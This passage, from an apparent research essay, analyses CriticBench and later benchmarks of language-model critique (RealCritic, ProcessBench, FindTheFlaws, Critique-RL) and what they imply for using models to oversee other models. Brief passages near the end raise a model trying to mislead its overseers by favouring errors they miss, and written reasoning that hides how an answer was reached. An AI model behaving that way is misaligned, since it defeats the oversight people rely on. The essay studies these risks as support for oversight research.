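| 13b | 39.37 → 41.67 | 32.47 → 47.79 | 45.78 → 41.67 | 50.88 → 52.34 |
| 70b | 55.53 → 51.53 | 52.48 → 59.92 | 46.93 → 44.84 | 55.35 → 55.66 |

The chat models scored higher than the base models on critique at every size, though by only one point at 7b. They scored lower on generation only at 70b. Their ordinary correction scores were lower at every size, so the paper's claim about correction holds only in the oracle setting. The chat models apparently corrected a few more wrong answers but changed many more right answers to wrong ones. At 13b, the gap between the ordinary and oracle scores was 5.1 points for the base model and 10.7 for the chat model. A chat model trained to be obliging might well change an answer when asked to improve it, but the experiment did not test that. The chat models had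 also received supervised instruction training before RLHF, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

Few-shot prompting gave the best correction score in all ten models tested with both kinds of prompt, but the best critique score in only five. The tables therefore don't fully support the claim by Lin and colleagues that it is "always the better choice" for both tasks. The three LLaMA-2 chat models, GPT-3.5 and Phi-2 scored higher on critique with the zero-shot prompt for a verdict alone, LLaMA-2-7b chat by 18 points. These scores don show that the zero-shot prompt is better, because it instructs the model to find problems, and the two highest of the five, 69.9 and 67.6, are close to what a model would get by calling every answer wrong. The prompt may simply have made the models more likely to call an answer wrong.

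Vicuna-13b's results show how strongly this willingness to flag answers affects the score. Lin and colleagues report that it flagged 22.04% of the answers and scored 41.0 with the zero-shot prompt that asked only for a verdict. When also asked for an analysis, it flagged 4.8% and scored 11.8. These figures imply that about 69% of its flags were right in the first case and 70% in the second, compared with 52% for flags placed at random, while the share of errors it caught fell from 29% to 6%. Both scores are well below the coin-flip baseline, even though its flags were considerably more accurate than random ones.

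Auto-J and UltraCM are the evidence that training a model specifically to critique helps. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Auto-J from LLaMA-2-13b chat on GPT-4's judgements, 3,436 comparing two answers and 960 assessing a single answer. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained UltraCM from LLaMA-2-13b on 255,864 critiques by GPT-4. The training data mostly concerned general requests to chatbots, not reasoning questions with answer keys.

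Both critics, Auto-J and UltraCM, scored higher than the models they were built from. Auto-J scored 65.3, against 47.8 for LLaMA-2-13b chat with few-shot prompting and 58.4 with its best prompt. UltraCM scored 61.1, against 32.5 for its base model. Both also beat GPT-3.5's few-shot score of 59.9, the comparison Lin and colleagues draw, but not its zero-shot score of 69.9. Neither beat the baseline of always answering "wrong". The rules that turned their output into verdicts may have affected how often they were counted as saying "wrong".

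The evidence for critique training is therefore promising but incomplete. A later experiment avoids the F1 problem by measuring corrections. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that critique training raised the share of wrong solutions Qwen2.5-72B could correct from 39.7% to 50.0%.

### Right in one task and wrong in another

Lin and colleagues tested each model on generation, critique and correction for every question, then used a Venn diagram to show which tasks the model got right on which questions. Larger models had more overlap between the tasks and failed all three on fewer questions. Every model got only the critique right on a considerable share of the questions. Lin and colleagues conclude that models have knowledge that they do not express when they answer questions or correct answers.

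Lucky guesses could account for many of the questions in the verdict-only region, where a model correctly judges whether an answer is right but fails at both generation and correction. A verdict has two possible values, so a guess is right about half the time, whereas a guess at a sum or a program is almost never right. If a model failed both generation and correction on 40% of the questions, random verdicts alone would put 20% of all questions in this region.

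Larger models should also show greater overlap because they are more accurate. Suppose the three abilities were unrelated. A model that succeeded 40% of the time at each would get all three right on 6% of the questions and all three wrong on 22%. At 80% each, these figures would be 51% and 1%. Showing that larger models are more consistent, and not just more accurate, would require comparing each model's overlap with the overlap expected by chance at its accuracy. Lin and colleagues report no such comparison.

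CriticBench also reports questions where a model gave the right answer and made the right correction, but misjudged the answer it was asked to critique. The paper calls this counterintuitive, since a person who can solve a problem can usually mark someone else's attempt. Some of these cases may be less strange than they look, because a model might reject a right answer and then give the same answer as its correction.

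### Weaker models judging stronger ones

The last finding is the most relevant to using models to check one another. Lin and colleagues grouped the answers by the model that wrote them, scored every critic on each group, and compared those scores with the answering model's score for critiquing itself. Strong critics generally did better than weak ones, and weak models' answers were easier to judge. Some weaker critics judged a stronger model's answers as well as or better than that model did, and UltraCM came close to GPT-4 at judging GPT-4's answers.

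The finding that weak models' answers are easier to judge is again confounded by error rates. Based on their generation scores, about 68% of LLaMA-2-7b's answers are wrong, compared with about 26% of GPT-4's. A critic that catches 80% of errors and flags 20% of correct answers would score 84.5 on the first group and 67.3 on the second. Lin and colleagues suggest that weak models make more obvious mistakes, which may be true, but the scores would differ in this way even if all the mistakes were equally obvious.

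When a weaker critic beats a model at judging that model's own answers, the comparison is fairer because both judged the same answers, but the share of wrong answers can still decide which scores higher. A cautious critic might catch 40% of errors and flag 5% of right answers, while an eager one catches 90% and flags 60%. On LLaMA-2-7b's answers, the eager critic would score 83 and the cautious one 56. On GPT-4's, the eager critic would score 50 and the cautious one 52. A weaker model could therefore surpass a stronger one's self-critique just by objecting more often, especially where errors are common. The groups of answers are also small. GPT-4 wrote roughly 480, of which perhaps 120 are wrong, so a narrow win could be chance.

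A real effect is still plausible. Luo and colleagues' results suggested that a model critiquing its own answer has the same misconceptions that caused its mistakes, and a weaker model with different misconceptions might notice some of them. The few-shot prompts do not identify who wrote the answer, so if Lin and colleagues used them here, as they did for most of their analysis, a model's bias toward its own work is an unlikely explanation. They conclude that weaker models could sometimes "correct" stronger models' outputs better than those models could correct themselves, but the experiment compared only verdicts. It shows at most that a weaker model can sometimes spot a stronger one's mistake. Correcting the mistake also requires finding the right answer, the step at which most of these models failed.

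## What CriticBench scores say about using models to check other models

In critique-based oversight, a person or a weaker model makes the final judgement, so the critic doesn't need to find the right answer. It only has to point out problems that the judge would have missed. This relies on objections being easier to check than to find. For example, someone who could not find a bug in a long program may still be able to confirm it once a critic has pointed out the line.

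In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether model-written critiques help people evaluate text. They trained language models to critique summaries, each covering one aspect of a story or article, and asked people to list every flaw they could find in the summaries. People who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone.

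The readers might have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers added a stricter test. They asked writers to produce summaries with a hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Readers found the flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged 73% of the unaided readers' critiques valid and 71% of the aided readers' critiques valid, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

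Saunders and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The task took people at most ten minutes and was not especially hard for them. The model's critiques were still less helpful than human critiques.

### Discriminating and critiquing

Saunders and colleagues distinguish between generation (producing an answer), discrimination (telling whether an answer has a flaw), and critique (describing the flaw so that a person can understand it). By these definitions, the "critique" score in CriticBench measures discrimination, because it is based only on the model's verdict.

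Saunders and colleagues compared discrimination with critique using pairs of answers to the same question. In the discrimination test, the model chose the answer it rated less likely to be flawed. In the critique test, the model critiqued each answer, and a person judged whether the critiques were valid and how serious the flaws were. The answer with the less serious flaw won. On summaries, discrimination picked better answers than critique did. The models could apparently recognise some bad summaries but not explain what was wrong with them, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. OpenAI called reducing the gap an important priority in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), particularly for supervising models that might hide information.

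Using pairs also avoids a weakness of CriticBench. Each CriticBench question apparently comes with only one answer, so a critic could beat chance by recognising hard questions and rejecting their answers. Saunders and colleagues chose pairs partly to avoid confusing hard questions with bad answers.

### Right verdicts with poor critiques

Tang and colleagues measured how often a right verdict comes with a poor critique. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an Alibaba model newer than any Lin and colleagues tested, critiqued answers to 100 MATH problems from CriticBench, and graduate students in science and engineering assessed the critiques. A critique with a right verdict counted as poor if it missed the real error in a wrong solution or claimed an error in a correct one.

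| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good critique | 55.3% | 14.6% | 69.9% |
| Poor critique | 26.0% | 4.1% | 30.1% |
| Total | 81.3% | 18.7% | 100% |

In Tang and colleagues' table, 86% of poor critiques (26.0/30.1) had a right verdict and would therefore earn credit in CriticBench. They write that about 30% of low-quality critiques pass as high quality, but that figure is closer to the share of critiques with a right verdict that were poor, which is 32% (26.0/81.3).

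The 86% depends on an odd grading rule. A critique with a wrong verdict counted as poor only if its analysis contradicted its verdict, so a critique that missed an error and praised the solution throughout counted as good. If every critique with a wrong verdict counted as poor, the figure would be 26.0/44.7, or 58%.

The 32% does not depend on this rule, but it comes from one model, one subject and a small sample. The percentages fit 123 critiques, 100 of which had the right verdict, which would put the true share between about 24% and 42%. Even if the verdict matters most, as Lin and colleagues argue, anyone using these critiques to fix a solution would often have looked in the wrong place.

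### Scoring a critique by its correction

Tang and colleagues addressed this problem by scoring a critique on the correction it leads to. In RealCritic, the model writes a critique and a corrected solution in one response, and it gets credit only if the final answer is right. The main test uses 2,093 solutions to maths and science questions. About half are correct, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%.

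OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored an average of 65.6% when judging other models' solutions. Five conventional models, including GPT-4o, scored between 55.1% and 61.0%. When the models critiqued their own solutions, the five conventional models lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points on average, while o1-mini gained 3.3.

That gain, which Tang and colleagues take as a sign of strong self-critique, comes from two datasets on which o1-mini's first attempts were strangely poor. The model answered 20.1% of the College Math questions correctly, compared with 40% to 46% for the other models, and 68.1% of the ARC science questions, compared with at least 86.7% for the others. On the other six, self-critique lowered its accuracy by an average of 2.9 points.

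A model can also ignore the solution RealCritic supplies and solve the problem from scratch, in which case its score would measure generation instead of critique. Four of the six models, including GPT-4o, were more accurate when they answered the same questions from scratch than when they critiqued and corrected someone else's solution.

Tang and colleagues looked for this shortcut in 100 responses and found that 98% put the critique before the correction, as required. That order doesn't show that the critique helped, because a model like o1-mini could solve the problem in its hidden reasoning before writing the critique.

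Saunders and colleagues had used a better control, comparing revisions made after a critique with revisions made without one. Critiques helped only when the model selected the best of several critiques. Generating several revisions without critiques and keeping the best one appeared to work even better.

### Finding the first wrong step

In *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked critics to locate the error instead. (This is a different group from the Zheng and colleagues who wrote about Critic-CoT.) Their benchmark contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to maths problems, from primary school to olympiad level. A critic must name the first wrong step or state that every step is correct. Later errors don't count, because it is hard to say whether a step is right when it builds correctly on a wrong number.

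The score is again an F1, but with a different formula. If *a* is the share of flawed solutions in which the critic names the right step, and *b* is the share of sound solutions that it accepts, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A critic that rejects every solution has *b* = 0, so it scores zero on ProcessBench. CriticBench's formula would give the same critic 86.3 on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, because 75.9% of the solutions there are flawed. Across all of ProcessBench, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini 87.9.

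Zheng and colleagues also found that a right final answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning when problems are harder. Experts found faulty steps in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had the right final answer, compared with 18.8% for MATH and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The problem is probably smaller in CriticBench, because it draws on GSM8K and MATH and GPT-4 reviewed the reasoning as well as the answer. A benchmark of harder problems could not rely on an answer key in the same way.

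Even annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics found the solutions difficult to check, and they hesitated so often that the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions being checked, largely because too few annotators agreed on where the first error was.

### Errors marked by experts

Studies of oversight usually test whether a judge accepts good solutions and rejects bad ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that this is not enough, because a judge who rejects a bad solution for the wrong reason may fail on harder problems. Testing a judge's reasons requires solutions to difficult problems in which experts have marked the errors. *FindTheFlaws* provides five such datasets, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with a strictly logical grammar.

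The science set, GPQA Diamond Plus, has 191 graduate-level questions, each with a correct solution and a flawed one. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts revised most of them to make the errors more likely to fool a non-expert. The table gives percentages, and the third column is a share of all the flawed solutions.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Error correctly identified | Correct solutions accepted |
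|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.8 | 61.8 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1 | 65.4 | 58.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8 | 53.4 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o | 74.9 | 41.0 | 65.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1 | 31.4 | 54.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected almost all the flawed solutions, but it also rejected 62% of the correct ones and identified the error in only about half of the flawed ones. Every model failed to identify the error the experts had marked in at least a quarter of the flawed solutions it rejected. Some of these mismatches are probably matters of opinion, since even a model given the correct solution alongside the flawed one agreed with the experts about the first error only 74% of the time.

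On difficult medical questions, o3-mini judged 84% of solutions correctly, compared with 58% for a single clinician. Lojban was the only area where all the models did clearly worse than human experts. Recchia and colleagues conclude that better oversight methods may already be needed in practice, because experts working alone are no longer a dependable check in some fields.

Their programming data includes 648 arguments by GPT-4 that reach the right conclusion about whether a program works. Expert programmers found problems in 323 of them, an even higher share than in Tang and colleagues' test, although GPT-4 wrote some of the arguments after being told which conclusion to defend. Identifying the exact problems was hard for experts as well as models. On arguments of this kind, o3-mini's explanations matched an expert's in 24% of cases, and a second expert's matched in 26%.

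### Critics and judges since 2025

Training experiments can also separate a critic's skill at judging answers from its skill at helping to improve them. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained critics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful responses. A second model solved a problem, read the critic's comments and revised its solution. When the critic's reward depended only on the revised answer, some critics became too reluctant to object. They got better at judging right answers but worse at judging wrong ones. Others became too eager to object, with the opposite result.

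The researchers therefore split the training into two stages. They first rewarded correct verdicts, then rewarded successful revisions while keeping a smaller reward for correct verdicts. These are the results on MATH for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model.

| Critic's training | Right verdicts (%) | Right answers after revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9 |
| Example critiques only | 66.5 | 44.2 |
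| Verdict rewards added | 78.7 | 45.9 |
| Verdict and revision rewards added | 82.8 | 48.6 |

Rewarding correct verdicts made them 12 points more accurate but raised the share of correct revised answers by only 1.7 points. A model could therefore improve a lot on a test like CriticBench and become only slightly more useful. Verdict training still had some value, since leaving out that first stage lowered the final result from 48.6% to 47.6%. That one-point difference may be noise, though, because Xi and colleagues report the best result from each stage of training.

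The reasons behind a verdict also matter when developers use a model as a reward model, which means using its judgements to train other models. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models' reasons for preferring one of two responses with those of human experts. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' almost 50% less.

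In one example, a user asked for advertisements of no more than 100 characters. Both models preferred the response that kept to the limit. o3 based its choice on the actual length of the ads, while o3-mini credited the response for a heading saying the ads were under 100 characters. o3-mini also praised the emoji and overlooked that the other response never named the product.

Wang and colleagues describe their results as "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model pretending to share its trainers' goals. The results show superficial judging, which doesn't require pretence. Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' reasons, although valid reasons the experts left out didn't count. Training a judge only to make the right choice reduced the match with human reasons. Rewarding it for its reasons as well raised the match from 25% to 37%.

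Newer evidence also qualifies CriticBench's finding that models that answer questions better are usually better critics. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 critics on 3,872 pieces of step-by-step reasoning about sound recordings, and reports that answering accuracy does not fully predict skill as a critic. Size was an imperfect guide too, since the 3-billion-parameter version of one model was a better critic than the 7-billion version. Like Phi-2's low critique score in CriticBench, these results suggest testing a critic directly instead of inferring its skill from its answering accuracy.

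Zhao and colleagues also had people review 200 of the items on which their two model annotators agreed. Lin and colleagues don't report this kind of check on their own labelling.

### From the benchmark to real oversight

CriticBench uses short problems with known answers. A critic that can solve such a problem can compare its own answer with the one it is judging. By late 2024, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct could solve 96.7% of the GSM8K questions in RealCritic, so comparing answers would have worked well on them. This strategy offers little help with a large program or a research plan that the critic could not have produced. Saunders and colleagues add that some tasks may not break down into easier checks. Judging advice on climate change, for example, could raise economic questions that are just as hard.

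The mistakes in CriticBench also come from models that were trying to answer correctly. A model trying to mislead its overseers would favour errors they tend to miss. The flaws planted in Saunders and colleagues' summaries are closer to this, since unaided readers missed them 73% of the time, but they were written by people rather than models. Lin and colleagues' finding that weaker models can sometimes judge stronger ones is encouraging for oversight, but it is also based on ordinary mistakes.

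CriticBench doesn't have people read the critiques, so its scores don't measure whether a critique would help someone make a better decision. A fluent but mistaken critique could persuade a reader to reject good work. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, readers edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted, and the researchers acknowledge that some readers may have trusted the model too much.

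The answers in CriticBench come with written reasoning, which may not show how a model reached its answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in models' reasoning. On GSM8K questions, three DeepSeek-R1 models still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases without correcting the error in their written reasoning. Without planted errors, models recovered this way in fewer than 2% of cases, so it may be uncommon in normal use.

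CriticBench has practical advantages over tests that come closer to real oversight. Its data is public, so other researchers can repeat a test without hiring experts. The clinicians who reviewed answers for FindTheFlaws, by comparison, spent a median of 29 minutes on each question.

CriticBench can also serve as a minimum test. A critic that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones in school mathematics is unlikely to be much help with harder work. Balanced accuracy would suit this purpose better than F1, which penalises cautious critics.

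Even a critic that fails this test could sometimes be useful. Saunders and colleagues tested models on adding six-digit numbers and found that using the models' critiques to choose answers worked better than using the models' own verdicts. A program checked whether each critique was valid, so doubtful objections did no harm. A person could use an unreliable critic the same way if its objections are as quick to check as a claim that one digit in a sum is wrong.
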